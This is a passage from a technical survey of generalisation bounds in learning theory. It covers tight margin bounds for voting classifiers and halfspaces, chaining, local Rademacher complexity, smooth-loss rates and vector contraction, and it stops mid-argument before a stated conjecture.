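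*Margin-Based Generalization Lower Bounds for Boosted Classifiers* (2019) gave the first margin-based lower bound for weighted votes, two decades after the first upper bound. The motive was partly practical. It makes sense to design a boosting algorithm that minimises a bound if the bound is provably tight, but an algorithm that minimises a loose bound may be minimising the wrong thing.

### Bounds that shrink with the margin error

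The voting bounds below all depend on the quantity

q = ln N / (θ²n),

which is 0.017 for 1,000 base classifiers, 10,000 examples and a margin of 0.2. In the plain voting bound, which combines contraction, the hull rule and Massart's lemma, the true error exceeds τ by at most 2√(2q), or 0.37 in this example, plus a small term for the failure probability. Its rate, meaning the formula without constant factors, is √q.

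The 1998 bound of Schapire and colleagues has the slightly worse rate √(q ln n). A year later Leo Breiman studied votes with τ = 0, whose margin exceeds θ on every training point, and obtained q ln n. This is a large improvement when q is small, because q is then much smaller than √q. Gao and Zhou joined the two results in *On the Doubt about Margin Explanation of Boosting* (2010), which appeared in a journal in 2013. Their rate is

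√(τ q ln n) + q ln n.

They call it the kth margin bound, because we can set θ to the kth smallest margin in the sample, for any k.

This is a first-order bound, meaning that its leading term shrinks with the training error. Variance is the reason to expect such a bound: if an event has probability τ, its frequency in n examples typically deviates from τ by about √(τ/n), which is small when τ is small. The plain recipe misses this effect because McDiarmid's inequality and the contraction lemma use only the range and slope of the losses. Gao and Zhou's bound captures it but adds a factor of ln n. With 10,000 examples, its leading term has a smaller rate than √q only if τ is below 1/ln n, or about 11%.

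Halfspaces, which are linear classifiers whose boundary passes through the origin, have a similar history. If the weight vector and the inputs have length at most 1, the same formulas apply with ln N replaced by 1, so q = 1/(θ²n). For inputs of length up to R, θ becomes θ/R. Bartlett and Mendelson's bound has the rate √q. David McAllester proved a first-order bound in 2003, but it contained an extra term of order √(ln n / n) that did not vanish at τ = 0. Grønlund, Kamma and Larsen (2020) removed that term in *Near-Tight Margin-Based Generalization Bounds for Support Vector Machines* and obtained the same rate as Gao and Zhou.

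### How to build a bad case

The same paper contains a lower bound for halfspaces. Its bad case has K possible inputs, all equally likely and all labelled +1. Input i has the value 1/√2 in coordinate i and in one extra coordinate shared by all inputs, and 0 elsewhere. A weight of √2·θ on the shared coordinate gives every input a score of θ, and a slightly larger weight puts the score just above θ. Adding a weight of −2√2·θ on coordinate i lowers the score of input i to about −θ, so the classifier misclassifies it. Each such mistake adds 8θ² to the squared length of the weight vector. The squared length cannot exceed 1, so a classifier can make nearly 1/(8θ²) of these mistakes. For θ = 0.05, the maximum is 49.

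Now suppose we choose the mistakes after seeing the sample. With 2,500 inputs and 10,000 examples, each input appears four times on average, but about 46 never appear. The classifier that is wrong on exactly those 46 has a margin error of zero and a true error of about 1.8%. With only 1,000 inputs, every input almost certainly appears. The 49 rarest have a total probability of 4.9% but make up only about 2% of the sample, so a classifier that is wrong on them has a generalisation gap of about 2.9 percentage points. The plain bound on the gap, 2/(θ√n), is 40 percentage points.

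The general formula follows from the same two situations. For τ = 0, we need about 1/θ² inputs that never appear in the sample, which happens when K is about n/ln(θ²n). The true error is then of order ln(θ²n)/(θ²n), which is q ln(1/q). For larger τ, the classifier errs on roughly the fraction τ of inputs that are rarest in the sample. As τ shrinks, these inputs fall further short of their expected counts, by a number of standard deviations that grows like √(ln(1/τ)). This adds a logarithm to the variance effect and gives √(τ q ln(1/τ)).

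For votes, Grønlund, Kamma and Larsen (2020), in *Margins are Insufficient for Explaining Gradient Boosting*, use the same trick on a uniform set of inputs. They take the base classifiers from a random construction, and show that N of them are enough for votes to make mistakes on most sets of inputs whose size is of order ln N/θ², while keeping a margin of at least θ in one direction or the other on every input. The result has the same form in both cases. With constant probability, the sample admits a classifier with a margin error of at most τ, whose true error exceeds its margin error by at least

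c·( √(τ q ln(e/τ)) + q ln(1/q) ),

where c is an unspecified positive constant.

The lower bound for votes requires θ to lie between 1/N and a small constant (1/40 in the original statement), and n to be somewhat larger than ln N/θ² but not extremely large compared with N. The lower bound for halfspaces requires θ to be below a small constant and n to be at least (1/θ²)^1.001. Larsen and Schalburg (2025) noticed in *Tight Generalization Bounds for Large-Margin Halfspaces* that the halfspace proof still works when n is only a constant multiple of 1/θ², and they later made a similar observation about votes. The original theorems had ln n in place of ln(1/q), which is equivalent under the original conditions.

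The constants are very small. For τ above a certain threshold, both proofs construct a classifier whose true error is τ/e²⁸, and e²⁸ is about 1.4 trillion. Taken literally, this part of the halfspace proof needs θ below about 2 × 10⁻⁷ for the classifier to make even one mistake. This is not a practical limit, since the example with 49 mistakes works at ordinary sample sizes. But because the constants are so small, the lower bounds show how the worst gap scales with n, N, θ and τ and give almost no information about its size in a given problem.

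### The matching upper bounds

After 2020 the best upper and lower bounds differed by a factor of √(ln n / ln(e/τ)) in the leading term. Grønlund and colleagues conjectured, in the paper on votes, that the lower bound had the right rate. Larsen and Schalburg proved the matching upper bound for halfspaces in February 2025 and, in *Tight Margin-Based Generalization Bounds for Voting Classifiers over Finite Hypothesis Sets*, for votes in November. For votes, with probability at least 1 − δ, every vote satisfies

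error rate ≤ τ + c·( √( τ·( q ln(e/τ) + ln(e/δ)/n ) ) + q ln(1/q) + ln(e/δ)/n ).

The square-root term dominates when many training points have small margins. When none do, τ = 0 and the square root vanishes, leaving the term q ln(1/q). The two terms with δ account for the failure probability and are also of the right order.

The theorem holds for all θ from √(e ln N/n) to 1 at once, so we can choose θ after seeing the margins. In the example with 1,000 base classifiers, the lower limit is 0.043. Excluding smaller margins loses nothing, because the plain bound on the gap is 1.7 at the lower limit, where q = 1/e. The theorem for halfspaces has ln(e/q) in place of ln(1/q) and covers θ from 1/√n to 1.

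| Result | Rate of the gap |
|---|---|
| Plain recipe | √q |
| Schapire and colleagues, votes | √(q ln n) |
| Gao and Zhou, votes; Grønlund and colleagues, halfspaces | √(τ q ln n) + q ln n |
| Larsen and Schalburg, both | √(τ q ln(e/τ)) + q ln(1/q) |
| Lower bounds, both | √(τ q ln(e/τ)) + q ln(1/q) |

The plain recipe does well when a constant fraction of training points has a small margin. The factor √(τ ln(e/τ)) is 0.92 at τ = 0.5 and 0.57 at τ = 0.1, so the best possible rate is still √q up to a modest constant. The first-order bounds of Gao and Zhou and of Grønlund and colleagues are worse here by a factor of order √(ln n).

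When τ is small, the plain recipe is loose. The factor is 0.24 at τ = 0.01 and 0.09 at τ = 0.001. Since the leading term shrinks like 1/√n, a factor of 0.24 reduces it as much as a roughly 18-fold increase in the number of examples would. At τ = 0 the leading term vanishes, and the plain recipe becomes arbitrarily loose as q shrinks.

This advantage appears only with many examples, because of the term q ln(1/q). Suppose again that N = 1,000, θ = 0.2 and τ = 0.01. With 10,000 examples, √(τ q ln(e/τ)) is 0.031 and q ln(1/q) is 0.070, so the term without τ is larger. With a million examples, the two terms are 0.0031 and 0.0015, while √q is 0.013. These figures leave out the constants. The plain recipe has a known constant, 2√2, but Larsen and Schalburg's c is unspecified, so we can't calculate the sample size at which their bound becomes smaller. They concede that their improvement over the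 previous bounds is small. At 10,000 examples and τ = 0.01, the factor they removed is only about 1.3.

### Contraction applied to a smaller function

The proof for votes starts with a technique that Schapire and colleagues introduced in 1998. Take a vote f and draw k base classifiers at random, each with probability equal to its weight in f. Let g be their unweighted average. On any input, the expected output of g equals the output of f, and by Hoeffding's inequality the two outputs differ by more than θ/2 with probability at most 2exp(−θ²k/8). There are at most Nᵏ possible averages, so a union bound, which adds up their failure probabilities, can bound all their generalisation gaps simultaneously by a term of order √(k ln N / n).

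We then need to get from g back to f. On new data, f may be wrong while g has a margin above θ/2. On the training sample, f may have a margin above θ while g has a margin of at most θ/2. Schapire and colleagues showed that each of these probabilities is exponentially small in θ²k and added the bounds to the gap. To make them negligible, k has to be about ln n / θ², so the union bound contributes √(q ln n), which is the source of the factor ln n.

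But the rounding errors on new data and on the sample largely cancel. If replacing f by g often turns a wrong answer into a comfortably right one on new data, it does so about as often on the training sample. An exact calculation includes a negative term for the rounding errors on the sample, which the earlier proofs dropped, as an upper bound allows. Larsen and Schalburg kept it, so they only had to bound the difference between a rounding error's average on new data and its average on the sample. That difference is itself a generalisation gap, so Rademacher complexity applies to it.

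To use the contraction lemma, the rounding error has to be written as a fixed function of one real number. The margin of g on an example is the average of k independent draws, each +1 or −1, whose mean is the margin u of f. The probability that the margin of g exceeds θ/2 therefore depends only on u. Let φ(u) be this probability for u ≤ 0. The error being measured drops to 0 once u is positive, so to avoid a jump, φ is made to fall linearly from φ(0) to 0 as u goes from 0 to θ, much like the ramp loss.

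The function φ is far flatter than the ramp. With θ = 0.2 and k = 1,000, a vote with margin 0 would need an average above 0.1 from 1,000 fair coin tosses, which has a probability of about 0.0007. So φ never exceeds 0.0007, and its steepest slope is about 0.08, whereas the ramp has height 1 and slope 5. In general, the Lipschitz constant of φ is at most

c·exp(−θ²k/c)·(θk + 1/θ).

The proof then applies contraction, the hull rule and Massart's lemma as in the plain recipe, with this small constant in place of the ramp's 1/θ. The rounding error therefore contributes only about exp(−θ²k/c)·√q, compared with exp(−θ²k/c) in the 1998 proof.

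For the gap of g, Larsen and Schalburg group the votes by margin error and use an inequality that takes the variance into account, which gives about √(τ k ln N / n). The whole gap is then, apart from lower-order terms, at most a constant times

√(τ k ln N / n) + exp(−θ²k/c)·√q.

If k is a large enough multiple of ln(e/τ)/θ², the exponential is smaller than τ and the first term becomes √(τ q ln(e/τ)), so the number of draws no longer has to grow with n.

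So the two lemmas are sharp enough to give the optimal rate. The plain recipe loses the factor √(τ ln(e/τ)) because it applies them to the ramp loss, which accounts for the whole error. The 2025 proof uses the lemmas to bound only a tiny correction. It bounds the rest with a union bound over the averages g, which can be tighter when the variance is small.

The idea appeared first in the paper on halfspaces. Its proof rounds the weight vector by randomly projecting it to k dimensions and then randomly rounding the result to a grid. The margin after rounding again depends only on the original margin, because the distribution of a Gaussian projection is unchanged by rotation, but the proof first has to add a coordinate to each input so that all inputs have the same length.

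### What the lower bounds leave open

If the base class is infinite with VC dimension d, the lower bound for votes still holds with d in place of ln N. Høgsgaard and Larsen proved the best upper bound in *Improved Margin Generalization Bounds for Voting Classifiers* (2025), but it does not quite match the lower bound. It has ln(1/q)·(ln ln(1/q))² in place of both logarithms, where q = d/(θ²n). Larsen and Schalburg tried to extend their technique to this setting but could not.

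The classifier in the bad case makes its mistakes exactly where the sample is thinnest, which no sensible training procedure would do on purpose. Grønlund and colleagues therefore proved another lower bound for halfspaces, which applies to every learning algorithm. They use about 1/θ² orthogonal inputs. The algorithm can learn an input's label only by seeing that input, and it must see some inputs many times because their labels are noisy. For any algorithm, some distribution over such inputs has a classifier with margin error below τ, but with probability at least 1/100 the algorithm's error is at least τ plus a constant times (√(τq) + q). This is the rate of the uniform lower bound without the logarithms, so a good algorithm could avoid at most the logarithmic factors.

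For votes at τ = 0, Høgsgaard and Larsen show that a majority vote over three large-margin classifiers has the optimal expected error. Earlier work had found that AdaBoost's error is worse than optimal by a logarithmic factor.

A lower bound also does not limit guarantees that use other information. In experiments by Grønlund and colleagues, AdaBoost had a mean margin of 0.170 on a forest-cover dataset and LightGBM, a widely used gradient booster, had 0.028. Any bound in terms of θ, τ, n and N alone would favour AdaBoost, but LightGBM had the lower test error, 2.9% against 3.3%. The mismatch probably arises because LightGBM's trees output values near zero on nearly all points. These outputs barely change a prediction, but the trees still take up some of the total weight, which shrinks the margin.

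The lower bound does not cover this situation, because all its base classifiers output +1 or −1. Grønlund and colleagues proved a bound that also depends on how far the individual trees' outputs lie from the vote's output. Its rate is never worse than Gao and Zhou's, and on the forest-cover data it ranks LightGBM slightly ahead, in line with the test errors. They caution that small outputs may not be the only explanation.

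## Sharper theorems for models with one real-valued output

The optimal margin bounds still use Massart's lemma and contraction, but apply them to a function far flatter than the ramp loss. Several more general theorems improve on direct use of the two lemmas in a similar way. Some apply Massart's lemma to vectors with smaller norms, and others replace the steepest slope of the loss with its slope where the loss is small. These theorems mostly improve the rate, and their constants can be so large that direct use of the lemmas still gives a smaller bound at ordinary sample sizes.

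### Chaining

The bound in Massart's lemma depends on the number of vectors, even when some are nearly identical. We can reduce this number by rounding each vector to a nearby grid vector and allowing ε for the rounding. But ε covers the worst case, in which the rounding errors align perfectly with the random signs on all n examples, and this rarely happens. The rounding errors are themselves a set of short vectors, so we can round them to a finer grid and apply Massart's lemma again. Repeating this at finer and finer scales is called chaining. According to van Handel's *Probability in High Dimension* (2014), Andrey Kolmogorov developed the method in 1934, and Richard Dudley later gave it its general form.

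Measure the distance between two vectors by ‖a − b‖/√n, the root mean square difference between their entries. The covering number N(ε) of a set A is the smallest number of vectors such that every member of A lies within ε of at least one of them. Suppose that all of A lies within distance D of some vector v, and let εⱼ = D/2ʲ. For each j, choose a cover of A at scale εⱼ with N(εⱼ) vectors, using v alone for j = 0, and let a⁽ʲ⁾ be the vector in it closest to a. Then

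a = v + (a⁽¹⁾ − v) + (a⁽²⁾ − a⁽¹⁾) + … + (a⁽ᵐ⁾ − a⁽ᵐ⁻¹⁾) + (a − a⁽ᵐ⁾).

The fixed vector v contributes nothing on average. Both ends of the j-th link, a⁽ʲ⁾ − a⁽ʲ⁻¹⁾, are close to a, so the link's Euclidean length is at most (εⱼ + εⱼ₋₁)√n = 3εⱼ√n. There are at most N(εⱼ)² different j-th links, and Massart's lemma bounds their complexity by 6εⱼ√(ln N(εⱼ)/n). The last term contributes at most εₘ, which vanishes as m grows. Adding the bounds for all the links and comparing the sum with an integral gives Dudley's entropy integral:

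R(A) ≤ (12/√n) · ∫₀ᴰ √(ln N(ε)) dε.

Sridharan's *Learning From An Optimization Viewpoint* (2012) has the constant 10 instead of 12, but its proof contains an arithmetic error. It gives the sum of 2εⱼ² and 2εⱼ₋₁² as 6εⱼ², but εⱼ₋₁ = 2εⱼ, so the sum is 10εⱼ². The triangle inequality, used above, gives 9εⱼ² and hence the constant 12.

How much chaining improves the bound depends on how fast the covering numbers grow as ε shrinks. For the 1-Lipschitz functions from [0, 1] to [0, 1], the logarithm of the covering number is of order 1/ε. With a single grid, choosing ε to balance ε against √(1/(εn)) gives a bound of order n^(−1/3) on the largest generalisation gap. Chaining gives n^(−1/2), because 1/√ε has a finite integral near zero. For 10,000 examples, these rates are 0.046 and 0.01, ignoring constants. The n^(−1/2) rate cannot be improved, because even a single non-constant function has fluctuations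 of order 1/√n.

For Lipschitz functions of two or more variables the integral diverges. The remedy is to stop the chain at some scale α, which replaces the bound by

4α + (12/√n) · ∫ from α to D of √(ln N(ε)) dε

for the best α. In three or more dimensions, k, this gives the rate n^(−1/k), which van Handel shows to be sharp when the inputs have a bounded density. In two dimensions it gives (ln n)/√n, but the correct rate is √(ln n)/√n.

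### Why the logarithm disappears for VC classes

Counting labellings bounds the Rademacher complexity of a class of VC dimension d by √(2d ln(en/d)/n). Chaining removes the logarithm because the covering numbers of such a class have a bound that does not depend on n.

Van Handel proves this by discarding examples. Suppose that m output vectors, with entries 0 and 1, all lie more than ε apart, so that any two disagree on more than a fraction ε² of the examples. If we draw r of the n examples at random, two given vectors agree on all r with probability at most (1 − ε²)ʳ, which is at most exp(−ε²r). When r is at least 2 ln m/ε², that probability is at most 1/m². There are fewer than m² pairs, so there is some choice of r examples on which all m vectors are distinct.

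The Sauer–Shelah lemma then gives m ≤ (er/d)ᵈ. The right side doesn't depend on the sample size n and depends on m only through ln m, so ln m is at most of order d·ln(1/ε). If we can't add another vector to the collection, every vector lies within ε of one of the m, so the collection is a cover. Since √(ln(1/ε)) has a finite integral between 0 and 1, Dudley's integral is at most of order √d, and the complexity is at most a constant times √(d/n). This matches the lower bound for VC classes, so no better rate in d and n is possible.

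Dudley's integral removes the logarithm from Massart's bound but has a larger constant. For the threshold classifiers on 10,000 points, whose exact complexity is 0.0079, the integral gives about 0.12, while Massart's lemma alone gives 0.043. Because the logarithm grows so slowly, the integral gives the smaller bound only beyond about 10²⁹ examples.

A chain designed for thresholds gives a much better bound. It divides the sorted list of classifiers into four blocks, each block into four, and so on, with links from the middle of each block to the middles of its four parts. Step j has 4ʲ links of length at most √(1.5n)/2ʲ, and applying Massart's lemma to each step gives about 2.75/√n in total, or 0.027. The centred form of the lemma gives 0.021 without chaining, and its bound stays smaller until n is about 3.6 million.

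### Generic chaining

Dudley's integral can also be infinite when the quantity it bounds is finite. Van Handel's example is the sequence gₖ/√(1 + ln k) for k = 1, 2, …, where the gₖ are independent standard normal variables. The supremum has a finite average because the largest of the first k normal variables grows only like √(ln k). Almost all of the scaled variables are tiny, but the covering number at a fine scale gives the same weight to small variables as to large ones whenever they need separate balls.

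Michel Talagrand's generic chaining corrects this by ranking the regions of the set at each step of the chain, from the largest supremum to the smallest. The k-th region then contributes a term proportional to √(ln k) instead of √(ln N). Talagrand's majorizing measure theorem shows that for Gaussian processes, where normal variables replace the random signs, the best ranking gives an upper bound that is tight up to a constant factor. Generic chaining handles the Lipschitz functions of two variables, for which Dudley's integral is too large by a factor of √(ln n), or about 3 for 10,000 examples.

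The upper bound from generic chaining still holds for random signs, but it can be too large because a sign never exceeds 1. Witold Bednorz and Rafał Latała proved a bound that is tight up to a constant factor. It splits each vector into two parts, then bounds one by generic chaining and the other by the sum of its absolute values. These theorems rarely replace Dudley's integral in generalisation proofs, because covering numbers are often easy to estimate, whereas van Handel describes constructing a good ranking by hand as generally very difficult.

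### Localisation

Chaining cannot give a rate better than 1/√n for a class that contains two models with different outputs on a fixed fraction of the examples, because these two alone have a complexity of that order. But a training procedure tends to return a model with a small error, and such models often form a small part of the class. Bartlett, Bousquet and Mendelson use this fact in *Local Rademacher complexities* (2005) to obtain rates near 1/n.

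Massart's lemma shows where the gain comes from. If the losses are 0 or 1 and a classifier has an average training loss of at most r, its loss vector has length at most √(rn). For N such classifiers the lemma bounds the complexity by

ψ(r) = √(2r ln N / n).

The plain recipe in effect uses r = 1, which gives a bound of 0.037 when N = 1,000 and n = 10,000. With the same N and n, r = 0.01 gives a bound of 0.0037.

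The random deviation of the gap has to shrink as well, and McDiarmid's inequality is too crude for that. Bartlett and colleagues use Talagrand's concentration inequality instead. If every loss in a class lies in [0,1] and has variance at most r, then with probability at least 1 − e⁻ˣ the largest gap is at most

2(1 + α)Rₙ(F) + √(2rx/n) + (1/3 + 1/α)·x/n

for any α > 0. With n = 10,000, r = 0.01, α = 1 and a failure probability of 1%, the last two terms add up to 0.0036, compared with 0.015 from McDiarmid's inequality. The price is the factor 1 + α on the complexity. Losses in [0,1] satisfy f² ≤ f, so their variance is at most their mean, and a small error automatically implies a small variance.

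The bound on the error depends on r, which is itself a bound on the error. Vladimir Koltchinskii and Dmitry Panchenko resolved this apparent circularity by iteration. Suppose the training error is zero and ψ(r) = √(0.01·r), ignoring constants and deviation terms. Starting from r = 1, the error is at most 0.1. The trained model therefore belongs to the smaller class with r = 0.1, for which ψ is 0.032. The next rounds give 0.018 and 0.013, and the sequence converges to 0.01, the solution r* of ψ(r) = r. This fixed point is the square of the first bound, 0.1, which is how 1/√n becomes 1/n.

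The general theorem needs no iteration. Let ψ(r) be an upper bound on the complexity of the functions whose average training loss is at most r, and let ψ be sub-root: non-negative and non-decreasing, with ψ(r)/√r non-increasing. A result of Bousquet, Koltchinskii and Panchenko, which Bartlett and colleagues build on, then states that for losses in [0,1], with probability at least 1 − e⁻ˣ, every f satisfies

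μ(f) ≤ c·( μ_S(f) + r* + (x + ln ln n)/n )

with an unspecified constant c.

For the 1,000 classifiers, r* is 2 ln N/n, or 0.0014. An elementary argument gives the same order of magnitude. A classifier with true error e labels the whole sample correctly with probability (1 − e)ⁿ, which is at most exp(−en). So with 99% probability, every one of the 1,000 classifiers that has zero training error has a true error of at most 0.00115.

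The complexity, as a function of r, can fail the sub-root condition. Bartlett and colleagues fix this by adding to the class every function on the line segment between a member and a chosen centre. If the enlarged class contains a function at distance √s from the centre, it also contains a scaled-down copy at any smaller distance √r, and scaling multiplies the signed sum by √(r/s). The complexity therefore cannot fall faster than √r as r decreases. Bartlett and colleagues also prove a version in which the sample alone determines the fixed point, and show that this fixed point is within a constant factor of the one that depends on the unknown distribution. For kernel methods, which are linear models in a transformed space, we can compute the sample-based fixed point from the eigenvalues of the matrix of similarities between training inputs.

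### Localisation with noisy labels

If the best model in the class has a loss of 0.2, the theorem above gives a bound of at least 0.2c, where c > 1. To get a fast rate towards the best model f*, we must apply localisation to the differences f − f*. This requires their variance to be at most a constant times their mean, which no longer holds automatically.

For the squared loss, the variance of the loss difference between a model h and the best model h* is at most a constant times the excess loss of h if the class is convex and all scores and labels lie between −B and B. By convexity, the expected loss of h exceeds that of h* by at least the average of (h(x) − h*(x))². The squared loss is 4B-Lipschitz on this range, so the variance of the loss difference is at most 16B² times the same average, and hence at most 16B² times the excess loss. In classification, whether such a bound holds depends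 on the labels, in particular on how often the probability of a label is close to 1/2.

Three examples show how the shape of the class determines the rate. The local complexities in the table omit constants that come from the loss.

| Class | Complexity at radius r | Fixed point | Whole class, n = 10,000 | Fixed point, n = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 classifiers, best one perfect | √(2r ln N / n) | 2 ln N / n | 0.037 | 0.0014 |
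| Linear regression with 10 features | √(10r / n) | 10/n | 0.032 | 0.001 |
| Lipschitz functions on an interval | r^(1/4) / √n | n^(−2/3) | 0.01 | 0.0022 |

The last row combines both techniques, because Dudley's integral up to the scale √r bounds the local complexity. *Error Analysis of Deep Learning* reviews the corresponding result for neural networks. In regression with a target function of smoothness β in k dimensions, networks of suitable size reach a squared error of order n^(−2β/(2β+k)), up to logarithmic factors, if training finds the exact minimum of the training loss. With β = k = 1, this is n^(−2/3) again.

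The review also describes a shortcut that needs no fixed-point equation. Instead of the largest gap, we can bound the largest value of

2·(gap of f) − (excess loss of f).

A poor model must now have a very large gap to attain the supremum. If models with excess loss r have gaps of about √(Kr/n), the expression is about 2√(Kr/n) − r. Its maximum over r is about K/n.

Massart's 2000 paper made a gain of this kind for classification, improving √(H/n) to H/n, where H is the expected logarithm of the number of labellings. He applied the finite-set lemma only to the classifiers within a distance s of a fixed one. This gave a bound proportional to s√(H/n), and setting it equal to s² makes s² of order H/n. However, his final bound multiplies the smallest error in the class, measured by squared distance from the true label probabilities, by a constant C > 1. With noisy labels, that error is positive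 even for the best possible classifier, so the bound does not approach that error as n grows.

Later authors still follow the 2005 scheme closely. *Distributional Off-Policy Evaluation with Deep Quantile Process Regression* (2026) uses deep networks and data collected under one decision rule to estimate the distribution of rewards that another rule would earn. Its proof takes the sub-root function and the fixed point from Bartlett and colleagues, and the fixed point depends on the network's width and depth.

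*Deep learning* (2021), a survey of the field's statistical theory, adds that fast rates are possible under weaker conditions if the class is used only as a benchmark, so that the prediction method may return a model outside it. Such a method has to be more complicated than minimising the training loss.

### Smooth losses

Localisation alone does not change the worst-case slope used in contraction. For the squared loss, that slope is a poor measure of how much the loss varies, because the loss is nearly flat where it is small. According to *The Implicit Regularization of Dynamical Stability in Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2023), the rate from contraction is tight for Lipschitz losses such as the hinge loss but often loose for the squared loss.

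Srebro, Sridharan and Tewari (2010), in *Optimistic Rates for Learning with a Smooth Loss*, turned the observation into a theorem. A function φ is H-smooth if its slope is H-Lipschitz, which for twice differentiable functions means a second derivative between −H and H. If φ is also non-negative, then

|φ′(t)| ≤ √(2Hφ(t)).

Moving a distance s downhill from t brings φ to at most φ(t) − |φ′(t)|s + Hs²/2. Since φ is never negative, this expression must be non-negative for every s. At s = |φ′(t)|/H it equals φ(t) − φ′(t)²/(2H), so φ′(t)² ≤ 2Hφ(t). Srebro and colleagues use a slightly cruder estimate and get 4 in place of 2. The hinge loss has no such property, because its slope is still −1 at a score of 0.999, where the loss is only 0.001.

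A rough calculation shows what to expect. For a loss with slope at most D, the plain recipe bounds the expected loss of the trained model by L* + 2D·Rₙ, where L* is the smallest expected loss in the class and Rₙ is the complexity of the models. Suppose we could replace D by √(4HL), where L is the trained model's own expected loss. Then L ≤ L* + 4√(HL)·Rₙ, and solving for L gives

L ≤ L* + 4√(HL*)·Rₙ + 16H·Rₙ².

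If Rₙ is of order 1/√n, the excess is of order 1/n when L* = 0 and degrades gradually to 1/√n as L* grows.

The calculation is not a proof, because contraction needs a bound on the slope for every model and example, and a model with a small average loss may still have a large loss on a few examples. Srebro and colleagues therefore abandon the contraction lemma and use covering numbers. Take two models whose average training loss is at most r. The square root of an H-smooth non-negative loss is √(H/2)-Lipschitz, and it follows that the root mean square difference between the two models' losses is at most √(2Hr) times the largest difference between their scores on any example. So a cover of the scores gives a cover of the losses, at a scale that shrinks with r. Chaining then leads to the following bound on the complexity of the losses of models with average training loss at most r:

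21·√(6Hr)·(ln(64n))^1.5·Rₙ.

Here Rₙ is the complexity on the worst possible sample. The bound is proportional to √r, so it is sub-root, and its fixed point is 2646·H·(ln(64n))³·Rₙ². The logarithmic factor appears because the proof needs covers that are accurate on every example, not just on average.

Localisation then gives the final theorem, which has the form of the rough calculation with extra factors of ln n and a constant that Srebro and colleagues bound only by 100,000. The largest possible loss appears only in the terms for the failure probability, not in the leading terms.

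The bound is useless at ordinary sample sizes. For the loss ½(t − y)², which has H = 1, and linear models with weights and inputs of length at most 1, the complexity term in the proof is 109 times the fixed point when the training loss is zero. It falls below 1 only at about 5.4 billion examples. If labels also lie between −1 and 1, contraction gives 4/√n, or 0.04 for 10,000 examples. For convex losses and linear models, Srebro and colleagues show that a single pass of stochastic gradient descent achieves the theorem's rate without the logarithms or the large constant.

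Smoothness is necessary for the faster rate in large classes. Consider n equally likely inputs that are orthogonal and of length 1, with labels 1/√n or −1/√n chosen by coin toss. A weight vector of length 1 predicts every label exactly, so L* = 0. A sample of size n misses about 37% of the inputs, and any prediction of an unseen label has an expected absolute error of at least 1/√n. With the absolute loss |t − y|, every learning algorithm has an expected loss of at least about 0.37/√n. With the squared loss, guessing 0 on the unseen inputs adds only about 0.37/n to the expected loss.

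### Moreau envelopes and Gaussian inputs

A more recent line of work removes the large constants by assuming much more about the data. Zhou, Koehler, Sur and colleagues (2022), in *A Non-Asymptotic Moreau Envelope Theory for High-Dimensional Generalized Linear Models*, replace the loss with its Moreau envelope,

f_λ(t) = min over u of [ f(u) + λ(u − t)² ].

The envelope is never larger than f, because u = t is always allowed. It is a smoothed version of f, and approaches f as λ grows. Their theorem states that with high probability, for every linear model in the class,

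expected value of f_λ ≤ (training average of f) + λ·Rₙ²,

apart from a factor that is close to 1 for large samples.

The theorem assumes that the inputs are Gaussian and that the label depends only on the input's components along a few fixed directions and on independent noise. The proof uses Yehoram Gordon's comparison inequality for Gaussian processes to replace the random matrix of inputs with two random vectors. It does not use symmetrisation or contraction.

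The bound for a particular loss f depends on how far the envelope f_λ lies below it. If f is L-Lipschitz, moving from t to u lowers f by at most L|u − t|, so f_λ is at least f − L²/(4λ). The expected loss then exceeds the training loss by at most L²/(4λ) + λRₙ², and the best λ makes this L·Rₙ. Under these assumptions, symmetrisation followed by contraction gives a bound twice as large, 2L·Rₙ.

For the squared loss (t − y)², the envelope is exactly λ/(1 + λ) times the loss. With the best λ, and up to the same factor close to 1, the theorem becomes

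expected loss ≤ ( √(training loss) + Rₙ )².

With a training loss of 0.04 and Rₙ = 0.01, the right-hand side is 0.0441. The bound has the same rate as that of Srebro and colleagues, with no logarithmic factors and a constant of 1.

*Uniform Convergence with Square-Root Lipschitz Loss* (Zhou, Dai, Koehler and colleagues, 2023) identifies the key property, which is that the square root of the loss is Lipschitz. If its Lipschitz constant is √H, the same calculation gives the bound above with √H·Rₙ in place of Rₙ. All smooth non-negative losses have this property, and so do some losses with kinks, such as (|t| − y)². This loss arises in phase retrieval, the problem of recovering a signal from measurements that have lost their signs. It has a kink at t = 0 whenever y is positive, but its square root, ||t| − y|, is 1-Lipschitz.

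A bound this sharp needs the Gaussian assumption. Suppose the inputs are 2,000 equally likely orthogonal vectors of length 1, all labels are 0, and weight vectors have length at most 1. In a sample of 10,000, about 13 inputs never appear. The model whose weight vector equals one of these unseen inputs has a training loss of zero and an expected squared loss of 1/2,000, or 0.0005. Since Rₙ is at most 0.01, the Gaussian formula would give at most about 0.0001, which is five times too small. If the number of inputs is chosen to suit n, the factor by which the formula falls short grows like ln n. A bound that covers every distribution and every model in the class therefore needs at least one of the logarithms in the theorem of Srebro and colleagues.

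## Sharper theorems for several outputs and several layers

The scalar contraction lemma doesn't cover classifiers that compute K scores, s₁, …, s_K, and pick the class with the highest one. The margin of such a classifier is the score of the correct class minus the highest of the other scores, so the ramp loss depends on all K scores.

The scalar proof relies on splitting |a₁ − b₁| into a term for a and a term for b. If a₁ and b₁ are lists of K scores, the Lipschitz condition instead gives the Euclidean length ‖a₁ − b₁‖, which doesn't split this way.

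### A separate sign for every output

Maurer solved this by writing the length as an average of things that do split. For any vector v with K entries and new Rademacher signs ε₁, …, ε_K,

‖v‖ ≤ √2 · E|ε₁v₁ + … + ε_Kv_K|.

The constant √2 is the best possible, since the two sides are equal for v = (1, 1). For fixed signs, the sum inside the absolute value is linear in v = a₁ − b₁, so the scalar argument works again from there. Repeating it for every example gives the vector contraction inequality. If each φᵢ changes by at most L times the Euclidean distance between two lists of scores, then

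E[ sup over f of Σᵢ σᵢφᵢ(f(xᵢ)) ] ≤ √2 · L · E[ sup over f of Σᵢ Σ_k σᵢ_k f_k(xᵢ) ],

where f_k is the k-th output of the model f. The left side has one sign per example and the right side has one for every output on every example, nK in all. For K = 1 the inequality is weaker than the scalar lemma by a factor of √2.

Before 2016, the usual approach used Gaussian variables and Slepian's lemma, a deep comparison theorem. Maurer's proof is self-contained and also works for infinitely many outputs. As in the scalar case, each example can have its own Lipschitz constant Lᵢ. *Smoothness-Based Derandomization of PAC-Bayes Bounds* (2026) derives this version by applying the inequality to the functions φᵢ(z/Lᵢ).

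### Why one sign per example is not enough

It would be more natural to keep a single sign per example and measure the length of the signed sum of output vectors. Maurer considered the conjecture that, for some universal constant C,

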